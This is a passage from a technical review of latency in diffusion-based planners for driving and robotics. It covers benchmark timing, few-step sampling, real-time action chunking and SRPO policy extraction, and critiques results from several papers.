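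Most published driving scores come from tests in which the planner's computing time has no effect. Bench2Drive is built on the CARLA Leaderboard evaluation system, where the simulator pauses until the planner finishes and then advances the world by one fixed time step. Standard Bench2Drive scores therefore cannot reflect a planner's latency, as Ji and colleagues point out.

Reddy and colleagues compared DiffusionPlanner with its faster student on nuPlan, a benchmark containing 1,282 hours of recorded driving from four cities. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes its closed loop. A tracking controller follows the planner's path, and a simple motion model computes where the car goes. Other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car. The score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, speed limits, comfort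 and similar qualities, but not computing time.

In nuPlan's planning competition, simulated time pauses while the planner computes, according to the competition's documentation (2023). The simulation runs at 10 Hz, so each step represents 100 ms of driving, but the planner can compute for up to one second per step before the simulation times out. The path it plans from the information at one step determines the car's state at the next. A planner that takes 900 ms per step, nine times the length of the step, can therefore get the same score as one that produces the same paths in 9 ms.

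Tests that score a single planned path for each scene, without simulating what follows, also fail to show the effects of latency. On NAVSIM, one such benchmark, Wang and colleagues compared SWIFT with a version that waits for the large video model before every decision. The scores were almost equal, at 94.2 for SWIFT and 93.9 for the waiting version, although SWIFT took 198.4 ms and the waiting version took 927.6 ms. By contrast, a delay of one second made driving nearly impossible on Bench2Drive.

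### Did latency cause the collision?

nuPlan stops its simulated clock while a planner computes, so a path that takes 100 ms to compute takes effect at the same simulated moment as one that takes 10 ms. This undermines a claim in the February 2026 version of *RAPiD*. Reddy and colleagues showed a driving scene in which DiffusionPlanner reacts late and collides while their faster planner gets through safely, and in the caption they blamed DiffusionPlanner's latency of about 100 ms. Latency cannot have caused the collision unless they changed the simulator, and they describe no such change.

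The paper's supplement gives a better explanation, attributing the earlier reaction to the training reward. That reward raises the weight on comfort from two to five, lowers the weight on progress from five to two, and adds a term with a weight of five for keeping away from the vehicle ahead. A planner trained this way will tend to slow down sooner, however long it takes to compute.

The later version's scores fit this explanation. On nuPlan's validation scenes with reactive traffic, the student scored higher than DiffusionPlanner on collision avoidance (0.955 against 0.947) but lower on progress (0.885 against 0.937). The caption in that version is worded more cautiously about the collision, but it still attributes "timely decisions" to the student's efficiency.

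nuPlan also gives the faster planner no credit for its speed, because the simulation pauses while a planner computes. In those same reactive scenes, the student scored 82.13 overall and DiffusionPlanner scored 82.80. The student takes 82 ms less to compute each plan, which could be enough to close the gap in a simulation that keeps running during planning. The 4.7-point loss that Wang and colleagues reported at 100 ms makes this plausible, but it comes from a different planner on a different benchmark.

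### How to test a fast planner fairly

A fair test would run the slow and fast planners in the same simulator, each at its own latency and at the other's. This would show which planner makes better plans at equal latency and how much latency alone affects each planner's performance. Neither Wang and colleagues, Weng and Yun, nor Ji and colleagues ran this test on a multi-step diffusion planner and its distilled student.

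The delays should come from timing the complete pipeline on the computer that will go into the vehicle. The test should keep each delay paired with the scene that produced it, because UniAD's example suggests the slowest plans can coincide with the most dangerous moments. While a plan is late, the tracking controller should keep following the old path, as it would in a real car. Experimenters should also vary the delay and the decision period separately where the system allows.

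The test needs enough runs to detect a small loss. Wang and colleagues could measure a difference of 4.7 points with 660 runs per delay. In a test of 12 runs, one failure changes the success rate by more than eight percentage points. The test also needs scenes in which something changes just after the planner observes them, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, because a car following a half-second-old plan may drive almost perfectly on an empty, straight road.

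## Shorter sampling and computing while moving

Engineers can make a diffusion planner respond sooner without replacing it. The sampler can take fewer denoising steps or start from a rough plan instead of random noise, and the machine can keep moving while the network runs. A distilled student is worth its extra training only if it beats these faster versions, so beating the original 100-step sampler is much weaker evidence in its favor.

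### Where fewer steps stop working

DDIM can skip most noise levels with little loss in performance, but skipping too many makes the results worse. *STEP* (Li, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared the original 100-step sampler with shorter DDIM schedules on simulated robot tasks, using an RTX 4090. The scores below are success rates, except for Push-T, which is scored by the share of the target area that the block covers. These policies receive object positions instead of camera images.

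| Task | 100 steps (DDPM) | 4 steps (DDIM) | 2 steps (DDIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Transport | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Push-T | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Tool Hang | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Time per plan | 654–682 ms | 28–30 ms | 14–16 ms |

Four steps preserve most of the performance on three of these tasks, but two steps ruin it on three. On another task, stacking cubes, the success rate was 0.97 with four steps, 0.41 with two and zero with one. A single step produces a plan near the average of the valid plans, as in the van example. The number of steps needed also depends on the policy. A Push-T policy that used camera images scored 0.79 with two steps and 0.81 with 100.

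DDIM treats the network's noise estimate as constant across a step. Higher-order solvers such as DPM-Solver approximate how that estimate changes, using a second network evaluation or results saved from earlier steps, so they can take longer steps with the same numerical error.

A more accurate solver does not always give better driving. *LAP* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2025) compared first-order and second-order solvers on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes. Two first-order steps scored 78.52. One second-order step, which also takes two evaluations, scored 78.17, and ten second-order steps, which take 20, scored 77.13.

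### Starting from typical maneuvers

A sampler needs fewer steps if it starts near a sensible plan. In *DiffusionDrive*, Liao, Chen and colleagues took Transfuser, a planner that outputs one path from camera and lidar data, and replaced its output layers with a 20-step diffusion model. The score on NAVSIM barely rose, while planning time went from 0.2 to 130 ms. The new model also produced nearly the same path from 20 different noise samples, so it offered little choice between plans.

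Truncated diffusion starts from 20 typical paths, called anchors, found by clustering the human driving in the training data. Training adds only a little noise to each anchor, using the lowest 50 of 1,000 noise levels. The network learns to turn the anchor nearest to the human driver's path into that path, and to give the other anchors low confidence. When driving, the planner adds noise to the anchors, denoises them together in two steps and follows the path with the highest confidence.

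If one anchor passes the van on the left and another on the right, the network learns to correct the left anchor only from drivers who went left, so even its first estimate stays on the left. This explains why DiffusionDrive scores 87.9 with a single step, almost the same as with two.

| Planner | Steps | Planning time | NAVSIM score | Diversity of paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | none | 0.2 ms | 84.0 | 0% |
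| Transfuser with diffusion | 20 | 130.0 ms | 84.6 | 11% |
| The same with anchors | 2 | 13.8 ms | 85.7 | 70% |
| DiffusionDrive | 2 | 7.6 ms | 88.1 | 74% |

The last row adds a new decoder, which looks up scene features along each candidate path. The decoder accounts for 2.4 of the 3.5 points gained over the 20-step model. The diversity score measures how little the sampled paths overlap, and much of it comes from starting at anchors that are far apart. The score does not measure whether the planner gives each valid maneuver a reasonable probability.

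The complete system produces 45 plans a second on an RTX 4090, or one every 22 ms. Denoising takes about a third of that time, so further cuts to the sampler would save little.

### Starting from the previous plan

Consecutive plans usually resemble each other, so the Real-Time Iteration scheme in optimal control starts each optimization from the previous solution. *Real-time Iteration Scheme for Diffusion Policy* (Duan, Yin and Kragic, 2025) applies the same idea to denoising. After each action, the policy removes that action from the plan and repeats the final remaining action to restore the length. It treats the result as a partly denoised plan and runs only the last few denoising steps, often three, with the newest observation.

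On Push-T, this cut the time per plan from 816 to 25 ms on an A100, and the average score stayed at 0.91. The policy also replanned after every action instead of after every eight. Scores fell more on harder tasks, such as Tool Hang with camera images, where the average dropped from 0.82 to 0.68.

A few denoising steps may not change the plan enough for gripper commands, which jump between open and closed. Duan and colleagues divided the gripper values in the training data by ten, which makes the jump smaller but requires retraining. To avoid retraining existing policies, they scaled only the starting guess. That version took 100 to 153 ms on the grasping tasks, and its scores were slightly lower overall.

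They argue that denoising shrinks any error in the starting guess. This is plausible within one mode, where every step pulls the plan toward the same group of demonstrations, but their proof does not establish it. Their upper bound on the factor by which an error grows in one step is one plus a positive term, and guaranteeing that the error shrinks would require a bound below one. The claim also cannot hold everywhere, because in the van example two starting points just to the left and right of zero lead to paths five meters apart.

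A warm start therefore tends to keep the car on the side it has already chosen, which prevents wavering. If the gap on that side closes, a few denoising steps may not be enough to move the old plan to the other side.

STEP chooses its starting point from the current observation as well as the old plan. A small network with about one million parameters predicts the next action chunk from both, and the diffusion policy refines the prediction in two steps. Training with squared error makes the network predict an average, but the previous chunk usually shows which mode the robot has chosen.

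With two steps, STEP scored 1.00 on Lift, 0.86 on Transport and 0.64 on Tool Hang, close to the 100-step sampler, and took 17 to 19 ms. It scored only 0.49 on Push-T. Li, Cong and colleagues also tested it on a real arm with a low-power RTX 2050, with 20 attempts per task. The arm picked up a cube in 95 percent of attempts and stacked one in 80 percent using two steps of STEP, at about 20 ms per plan, compared with 60 percent on each task using two DDIM steps.

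They also report that four steps of STEP are 4.8 times as fast as eight steps of DDIM, but this figure is hard to interpret. On that computer, DDIM took 39 ms for four steps and 190 ms for eight, although doubling the steps should roughly double the time. STEP and DDIM took equally long at eight steps.

### Planning in a compressed space

Most of the numbers in a planned path are predictable from their neighbors because a car cannot jump from place to place. LAP removes this redundancy before planning. An encoder first learns to compress each vehicle's path into ten numbers, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the path from them. The diffusion model then denoises the ten numbers, and the decoder turns the result into a path.

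Compression makes it harder to relate the plan to lanes and obstacles. Zhang and colleagues therefore train LAP's internal features to match those of DiffusionPlanner, which works with full paths. In a smaller version of LAP, this raised the score on difficult scenes with replayed traffic from 74.13 to 76.49.

| Planner | Time per plan | Difficult scenes, replayed traffic | Difficult scenes, reactive traffic | Validation scenes, reactive traffic |
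|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionPlanner | 202.60 ms | 75.44 | 68.95 | 82.80 |
| LAP, one step | 18.81 ms | 78.11 | 69.05 | 81.82 |
| LAP, two steps | 21.69 ms | 78.52 | 70.53 | 82.23 |

LAP drives better than DiffusionPlanner in the difficult scenes and slightly worse in the validation scenes. It is also up to ten times as fast, but its fewer steps explain only part of the speedup. The second step adds 2.9 ms, so ten steps of LAP should take about 45 ms. The DiffusionPlanner baseline is also unusually slow, at 202.60 ms, which is twice what Reddy and colleagues measured and four times what Zheng and colleagues reported. Repeated scene encoding, as in the Autoware version, is again a possible cause.

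Single-step sampling still causes mode averaging after compression, because one step from pure noise averages compressed codes instead of positions. The route often determines the maneuver in nuPlan, so a planner can score well there and still average modes when two maneuvers are equally valid.

### Real-time chunking

Even with these shortcuts, the largest robot policies take longer than one control period to compute an action chunk, so the robot has to move while the next chunk is being computed. In synchronous execution, the robot finishes its current chunk and waits for the next one, whereas in asynchronous execution, the policy starts computing the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one.

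The difficulty is switching from the old chunk to the new one. Black and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that has to pass an obstacle. The policy starts computing a new chunk after action 3 and needs seven control periods to finish, during which the robot executes actions 4 to 10 of the old chunk. The old chunk passes above the obstacle and the new one passes below it, so if the robot switches at action 11, it has to jump from the upper path to the lower one. Averaging the two chunks softens the jump but steers the hand toward the obstacle, just as averaging the drivers steered the car into the van.

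Their method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. Let $H$ be the number of actions in a chunk, $s$ the number the robot executes between the start of one computation and the start of the next, and $d$ the delay in whole control periods. While the sampler computes the new chunk, the robot executes $d$ more actions from the old one. The sampler therefore treats those actions as fixed and fills in the rest, much as image editors use diffusion to fill in missing parts of a picture. In the obstacle example, the new chunk has to begin with seven actions on the upper path, so it is likely to continue above the obstacle.

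Fixing only the first $d$ actions often proved too weak, especially when $d$ was small, and the new chunk could still change strategy. The method therefore also pulls later actions toward the old chunk, with a weight for action $i$ of

$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}.$$

With 16 actions per chunk, a delay of four and $s = 5$, the first four weights are 1. The next seven are 0.71, 0.49, 0.32, 0.19, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. The last five actions extend beyond the end of the old chunk, so their weight is zero and the policy generates them freely.

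The weights take effect during denoising. At each step, the sampler estimates the finished chunk $\hat A$ from the unfinished one $A$, compares it with the old chunk $Y$, and corrects the network's velocity $v$:

$$v' = v + w\,(Y-\hat A)^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat A}{\partial A}.$$

The derivative gives the change to the unfinished chunk that would move the finished one closer to the old one. Computing it requires the extra backward pass that slows every denoising step of pi-0.5. The factor $w$ depends on the noise level, and Black and colleagues cap it because the correction became unstable with few denoising steps.

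The robot must not run out of old actions before the new chunk arrives, which requires $d \le s \le H-d$. The delay $d$ can therefore be at most half a chunk. For pi-0.5, with 50 actions of 20 ms each, this limit is half a second.

Black and colleagues first tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks with movements such as throwing, catching and balancing, where the robot can't hold its position and wait. They used chunks of eight actions, delays of zero to four control periods and 2,048 attempts per setting. Of the methods tested, it held up best as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks did poorly even without a delay.

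They then ran pi-0.5 on six real tasks with two arms: lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a batch of laundry and putting dishes in a sink. The normal delay was about six control periods. Adding 100 ms raised it to about 11 periods, and adding 200 ms raised it to about 16, which is 320 ms, or almost a third of a chunk. The comparison took 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time.

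The main measure was throughput, the share of a task that the robot completed divided by the time it took. With real-time chunking, throughput did not fall at either added delay, but it fell steadily when the robot stopped and waited. Real-time chunking's advantage was statistically significant only with added delay. Even excluding the pauses, the robot finished tasks sooner with real-time chunking, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. When the robot averaged chunks under added delay, it shook so violently that it triggered its protective stop.

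### Moving the work into training

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removed the backward pass. During training, the policy receives the first $d$ actions as input and learns to continue from them, so the sampler needs no correction at run time.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, adapted existing policies with a method called REMAC. Training draws a random delay $d$ and ignores errors in the first $d$ actions, since the robot will never execute them. It also gradually replaces the recorded actions in the input with the policy's own predictions, so the policy learns to correct its mistakes. REMAC adds at most 1.5 percent more parameters, which merge into the original network and take no extra time to run.

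On the same 12 simulated tasks, the success rate of an ordinary policy that switched chunks without smoothing fell from 0.828 without a delay to 0.451 with a delay of four periods, while REMAC's fell only from 0.888 to 0.779. Tests on a real arm measured the share of each task completed over 30 trials. In the hardest of three grasping tasks, REMAC completed 81 percent, the original real-time chunking 75 percent and synchronous execution 67 percent.

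Real-time chunking added 55 to 64 ms of latency on that robot, and its performance dropped markedly when the researchers injected another 150 ms of delay. Black and colleagues had found no loss with 200 ms, so robustness to delay seems to depend on the robot and the task.

The Motubrain Team (2026), in *World Action Models in Real Time*, found a larger gap between the versions. Their robot takes about 0.8 seconds from camera image to movement. When it picked objects off a conveyor belt, the policy trained to continue from earlier actions scored 96 out of 100, the original real-time chunking scored 30, and synchronous execution scored 20. The original method nudges the sampler toward the fixed actions but does not force a match, so jumps remained on this robot. When the robot fitted a block into a slot, a task where nothing moves during the wait, synchronous execution scored 72.5 and the trained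 policy scored 70. Each score is an average of only five trials.

### Acting before denoising ends

A more radical approach executes the action while it is still noisy. *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies* (Lauzier, Girard and Ferland, 2025) analyzes a controller that takes one denoising step, acts, and continues denoising as the machine moves. In the simplest case, one number $x$ measures how far the machine is from its target and changes according to $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, where $u$ is the action. If $A$ is positive, the error grows on its own. The demonstrator uses $u=-Kx$, and individual demonstrations scatter around this rule with standard deviation $\sigma$.

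The score of this distribution is $-(u+Kx)/\sigma^2$, so denoising pulls the action toward the demonstrator's rule:

$$\dot u = -K'(u+Kx), \qquad K' = \frac{g^2\alpha}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $g$ is the strength of the diffusion and $\alpha$ is the amount of denoising time that passes per unit of real time. The two equations form a linear system whose eigenvalues have the sum $A-K'$ and the product $K'(BK-A)$. Errors die out if the sum is negative and the product is positive. The demonstrator must therefore be able to stabilize the machine ($BK>A$), and denoising must correct the action faster than the error grows ($K'>A$). For positive $A$, the second condition becomes

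$$\sigma < g\sqrt{\alpha/A}.$$

In the paper's example, $A=2$, $B=1$ and $K=3$. If $g$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, $\sigma$ must be below 0.71. On a computer that denoises at a quarter of the speed, the limit halves to 0.35. Inconsistent demonstrations weaken the score, so the action follows the demonstrator's rule more slowly.

This bound is hard to apply to a real planner. It covers only machines with linear dynamics, ignores random noise in the sampler, and is not supported by a robot experiment. Lauzier and colleagues also drop the sampler's drift term, arguing that it only shifts the solution, but in common noise schedules that term is proportional to the action and would change the condition. Most importantly, they assume that the demonstrations cluster around one action. If some drivers pass a van on the left and others on the right, their actions have a large variance even if each group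 is perfectly consistent, and the bound does not describe that case.

### Reacting to something new

Moving while computing removes the pauses, but the robot still cannot respond to an event until the policy has observed it and produced a new action. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *FASTER* how long this takes when an event is equally likely at any moment. In their formulas, $L$ is the latency and $E$ is the time the robot spends executing actions from each chunk.

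| Execution | Shortest reaction | Average reaction | Longest reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | $L$ | $1.5L+0.5E$ | $2L+E$ |
| Asynchronous | $L$ | $L+0.5E$ | $L+E$ |

Asynchronous execution reduces the average reaction time by only half the latency. If the latency is 100 ms and the robot executes 25 actions at 50 Hz, the average falls from 400 to 350 ms. Replanning as often as possible, every 100 ms, would cut it to 150 ms, but every reaction would still take at least 100 ms.

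Asynchronous execution helps mainly by making such frequent replanning practical. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested versions of pi-0.5 that picked cubes from a conveyor belt and replanned after ten actions. The synchronous versions succeeded in 20 percent of trials because the robot kept stopping while the belt moved. The asynchronous versions succeeded in 60 to 75 percent.

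Real-time chunking can also slow a reaction, because it adds latency and pulls the actions after the first $d$ toward a plan made before the event. If a pedestrian steps into the gap to the left of the van, the planner should discard the old plan. The Motubrain Team acknowledge that the fixed actions become harmful when an obstacle appears suddenly, and that none of the methods they tested can handle this case.

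FASTER shortens the latency itself by finishing the first action of a chunk in one sampling step and using up to ten for later actions. Early actions need fewer steps because the current observation makes them less uncertain. The robot starts moving on the first action while the network refines the rest. However, Li, Han and colleagues found that their adaptation of FASTER did no better on the conveyor than real-time chunking, despite its lower latency. Their best method kept successive chunks continuous, which suggests that a fast response helps only if the robot can follow it smoothly.

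Another approach is to predict what the scene will look like when the robot acts. *FutureRTC* (2026) adds a module that estimates the future observation from the old one. This can help with a cube moving steadily along a conveyor belt, but it cannot predict the appearance of a pedestrian who was hidden behind a van in the last image.

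## Extracting one deterministic policy from a diffusion model

The methods so far all run the diffusion model while the machine is moving. Policy extraction uses it only during training, and a small deterministic network then computes each action in a single pass. Chen and colleagues call their version Score Regularized Policy Optimization (SRPO), and researchers later applied it to driving.

Like the network that drove into the van, SRPO's network gives one output per observation. It is no more expressive, but it is trained with a different objective.

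### Two directions of the same divergence

Let $q(a \mid o)$ be the distribution of demonstrated actions and $Q(o,a)$ the critic's estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$. The ideal policy would favor actions that demonstrators take and the critic rates highly:

$$p^*(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\, q(a \mid o)\, e^{\beta Q(o,a)} .$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much weight the critic's values get, and $Z(o)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If demonstrators never take an action, its probability stays at zero, however high the critic's value for it.

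A simple policy $\pi$ cannot match $p^*$ when $p^*$ has several peaks, so training has to find the closest fit. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions, and the result depends on their order:

$$\text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p^*}\!\left[\log \frac{p^*(a)}{\pi(a)}\right], \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{a\sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(a)}{p^*(a)}\right].$$

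The forward KL averages over the target's actions. It becomes large if the policy gives little probability to actions that are likely under the target, so a simple policy must spread its probability over every peak. The reverse KL averages over the policy's own actions. It becomes large if the policy takes actions that are very unlikely under the target, but the penalty for missing a peak is small.

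Suppose an action is a single number, and the demonstrations form two equal groups centered at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. We ignore the critic for now. Minimizing squared error gives 0, where the density of demonstrations is about 7.5 millionths of the density at a peak. The table compares 0 with either peak for a bell-curve policy with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Center of the policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
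|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| −1 or +1 | 24.3 | 0.7 |

Minimizing the forward KL centers the policy between the peaks, while minimizing the reverse KL centers it on one of them. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width, minimizing the forward KL is the same as minimizing squared error with a weight of $e^{\beta Q}$ on each demonstration. This method, weighted regression, was already common in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recorded data without further interaction with the environment. Fitting the width as well helps little, because minimizing the forward KL then gives a standard deviation of 1.02, still centered on 0, and only about four actions in ten fall within 0.4 of a peak.

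Minimizing the reverse KL drops a peak only because the policy is too simple to represent both. A policy that could represent two peaks would bring the reverse KL to zero by reproducing both in the right proportions. SRPO therefore loses modes because it combines this divergence with a deterministic policy.

### The gradient and its one unknown

SRPO trains a policy $\pi_\phi$ to maximize the critic's value minus a reverse-KL penalty for leaving the demonstrations:

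$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{o,\,a\sim\pi_\phi}\big[Q(o,a)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_o\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid o)\big].$$

Apart from constants, this is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to $p^*$. Writing out the penalty splits the objective into three terms:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(o,a)\big] + \frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a\mid o)\big] + \frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal H(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid o))\big].$$

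The first term rewards valuable actions, and the second rewards actions that demonstrators often take. The third, the policy's entropy, rewards randomness and is the only term that would reward the policy for keeping several actions likely. Chen and colleagues treat a deterministic policy as a bell curve with a fixed and vanishingly small width, so its entropy is constant and the third term has no effect on training.

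For a deterministic policy, $a = \pi_\phi(o)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\Big(\nabla_a Q(o,a) + \frac1\beta \nabla_a \log q(a\mid o)\Big)\Big|_{a=\pi_\phi(o)}\, \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(o)\Big].$$

The critic and the policy are ordinary networks, so backpropagation gives their gradients. The remaining factor, $\nabla_a \log q$, is the score of the demonstrated actions, which the diffusion model estimates as $-\epsilon_\theta/\sigma_t$ at low noise. Each training update therefore needs only one evaluation of the diffusion model per action and no sampling from it. Earlier methods with the same objective estimated the divergence by sampling actions from a model of the demonstrations, which takes a lot of compute when that model is a diffusion model.

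In the two-peak example, the score is $25\,(\tanh 25a - a)$. It is zero at the midpoint and almost exactly zero at −1 and +1. If the policy's action starts at 0.1, the score is about +22 and pushes it to +1. If it starts at −0.1, it ends at −1.

Adding the critic $Q(a) = -5a$ with $\beta = 1$ favors actions further to the left. A policy that starts at exactly 0 moves left, because the score is zero there and only the critic's gradient acts on it. It settles at −1.2, slightly past the peak. A policy that starts at 0.1 still moves right and stops at 0.8, even though the objective is ten units higher on the left. The critic's slope would have to exceed about 22 in magnitude to dislodge it. The peak the policy reaches therefore depends on both the critic and the starting point, and the policy can get stuck on the worse one.

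### Averaging the score over noise levels

To make such traps less likely, Chen and colleagues also use the diffusion model's scores at higher noise levels. Noise blurs the distribution of demonstrations, which widens its peaks and fills the valleys between them, so the policy can feel a pull from farther away. Each update draws a noise level $t$ between 0.02 and 0.98, adds noise to the policy's action to get $a_t = \alpha_t \pi_\phi(o) + \sigma_t\epsilon$, and replaces the score term by

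$$-\frac1\beta\, \omega(t)\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(a_t,o,t) - \epsilon\big), \qquad \omega(t) = \sigma_t^2 .$$

Subtracting $\epsilon$ doesn't change the average update, because the noise has a mean of zero, but it makes individual updates less erratic, because the network's estimate tends to rise and fall with the added noise. The technique comes from DreamFusion, which uses an image diffusion model to guide the creation of 3D objects.

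Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $p^*$ is no longer the optimum when the objective is averaged over noise levels, and that the score contains almost no information about the demonstrations at the highest noise levels.

In the two-peak example, the peaks merge once the noise is about as large as the signal ($\sigma_t/\alpha_t \approx 0.98$). With the paper's standard noise schedule, they are merged at about three quarters of the noise levels drawn in training, and the weight $\sigma_t^2$ favors those levels over the cleaner ones. Averaged over noise levels, the pull is toward 0 from every point between the peaks. Without a critic, the practical algorithm would therefore settle on 0, the average of the two peaks, which is the failure that the reverse KL was supposed to prevent.

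A critic that scores one side clearly higher can counteract this pull, and peaks that are farther apart stay separate at more noise levels. In Chen and colleagues' tests on two-dimensional distributions, averaging over noise levels helped the policy find better actions. On their benchmark tasks, the weighting hardly affected performance on the running tasks, but maze navigation was sensitive to it. The reverse KL in the derivation doesn't guarantee that the trained network will commit to one side of the van, so an engineer who wants it to should check that it does.

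### Training the critic on recorded actions

The policy follows the critic's gradient, so errors in the critic become errors in the policy. A standard critic estimates the value of a state by evaluating the action the current policy would take there. When training uses only recorded data, that action may never have been tried, and if the critic overestimates its value, no new experience will correct the mistake.

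SRPO uses implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only recorded actions. It trains a second network, $V(o)$, to estimate how much reward is attainable from an observation, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_\tau\big(Q(o,a)-V(o)\big)\big], \qquad L_\tau(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbf 1(u<0)\big|\,u^2 .$$

This is expectile regression. With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is ordinary squared error and $V$ approaches the average value of the recorded actions. A larger $\tau$ penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which moves $V$ toward the value of the better actions. If half of the recorded actions are worth 0 and half are worth 10, $V$ is 5 at $\tau=0.5$, 7 at $\tau=0.7$ and 9 at $\tau=0.9$. Chen and colleagues use 0.7 for running tasks and 0.9 for mazes.

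The critic then learns to predict the immediate reward $r$ plus the value of the next observation $o'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below one:

$$\min_Q\; \mathbb{E}\big[\big(r + \gamma V(o') - Q(o,a)\big)^2\big].$$

Neither step involves the policy, so engineers can train the critic and the diffusion model first and extract the policy afterward. But the policy's gradient depends on how $Q$ changes between actions, including actions that are not in the dataset. Expectile regression keeps those actions out of the critic's training targets, but it provides no information about their value.

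### Results on D4RL

Chen and colleagues tested SRPO on D4RL, a collection of recorded data for simulated control tasks. In the locomotion tasks, three simulated bodies learn to run. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must cross a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

Three methods in the comparison are especially useful. IQL uses the same kind of critic but extracts a Gaussian policy by weighted regression, which is the forward-KL method. IDQL samples many actions from a diffusion model and executes the one with the highest value. Diffusion-QL trains the diffusion policy itself to produce high-value actions.

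| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 |
| IDQL | 82.1 | 79.1 |
| Diffusion-QL | 88.0 | 69.6 |
| SRPO | 87.1 | 73.6 |

SRPO beat IQL on both groups of tasks, which fits the argument for the reverse KL. The comparison with IDQL isolates the effect of extraction better, because Chen and colleagues gave the two methods nearly identical critics and diffusion models. SRPO, which extracts a single action, scored five points higher than IDQL on locomotion and 5.5 points lower on AntMaze. One possible explanation is that running usually has one good gait for the policy to settle on, while a maze offers several routes.

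SRPO chose actions 25 to 1,000 times as fast as the other diffusion-based methods and needed at most 0.25 percent of their arithmetic. Its policy for the running tasks has two hidden layers of 256 units. Chen, Wang and Zhou (2024) later measured a smaller, 14-fold speedup in *Diffusion Policies Creating a Trust Region for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. SRPO took 0.22 seconds of inference per maze attempt, compared with about 3.03 seconds for Diffusion-QL and IDQL. Training did not speed up similarly, because SRPO still has to train the diffusion model. It took 9.4 hours, compared with 6.7 for Diffusion-QL and 14.6 for IDQL.

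Chen and colleagues tuned the fast policy carefully, choosing $\beta$ separately for each task, and the best values for locomotion ranged from 0.01 to 0.5. Trying six values takes only computing time in a simulator, but each value would need its own safety evaluation for a car.

The AntMaze result also looks weaker than the table suggests. Chen, Wang and Zhou found from SRPO's published code that it had used a newer version of the AntMaze data than methods such as IDQL in the same table. When they ran SRPO on the older version, its six scores averaged 60.1 (their table prints 30.1, apparently a misprint). SRPO trails IDQL by about 19 points on the same data, though some of that gap may be due to tuning, because they kept the settings the SRPO team had tuned for the newer data.

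In *Flow Q-Learning*, Park, Li and Levine (2025) considered D4RL saturated and reran several methods on OGBench, a harder set of simulated tasks. This time they tuned SRPO for each environment, and it succeeded in 80 percent of attempts at moving a single cube but only 11 percent of attempts in a large maze. IQL, which uses the same type of critic, managed 53 percent in that maze, so the critic type cannot fully explain SRPO's low score. ReBRAC, a well-tuned method with a bell-curve policy, reached 81 percent, so the maze did not require a policy that can represent several routes at once.

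### Extracting a driving policy from DiffusionPlanner

In the February 2026 version of *RAPiD*, Reddy and colleagues applied SRPO to DiffusionPlanner. Each action is an eight-second path for the car, made of a few hundred numbers, whereas an action in D4RL is three to eight numbers that drive a robot's joints for an instant.

Training had three stages:

1. The frozen DiffusionPlanner encoder converted recorded nuPlan scenes into features. A scoring function from a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model (PDM), gave each human driver's path a reward for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, comfort, progress and similar qualities.
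2. Expectile regression trained a critic on these features, paths and rewards.
3. The policy first learned from the recorded paths by weighted regression. It then followed the SRPO gradient, with DiffusionPlanner supplying the score.

Weighted regression minimizes squared error, so the policy can begin this last phase between two maneuvers. That is not necessarily bad in the two-peak example, because the score is zero at the midpoint and even a small difference in the critic's values can move the policy to the better side. If most demonstrators chose one side, however, the policy starts nearer to that side and needs a larger difference to reach the other.

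The critic was probably the weakest part of this design. It saw only the paths that human drivers took, and each recorded scene has one such path. It could learn that some scenes lead to better scores than others, but it had little evidence about how the score would change if the driver had taken a different path through the same scene. The policy needs that comparison. Human drivers also rarely collide, so the critic saw few examples of the paths it most needed to rate badly. (The July 2026 version adds paths that DiffusionPlanner generated.)

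The complete pipeline took 12.41 ms per plan, about eight times faster than DiffusionPlanner's 100.91 ms. Loading the data and encoding the scene probably take around half of the 12.41 ms, judging by the 6.5 ms of overhead in the later version. The total is close to the 12.6 ms estimated for a one-step student with the same encoder, so removing the noise input seems to save almost no time beyond what a single network evaluation already saves.

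In nuPlan's scenes with reactive traffic, the extracted policy scored lower than its teacher.

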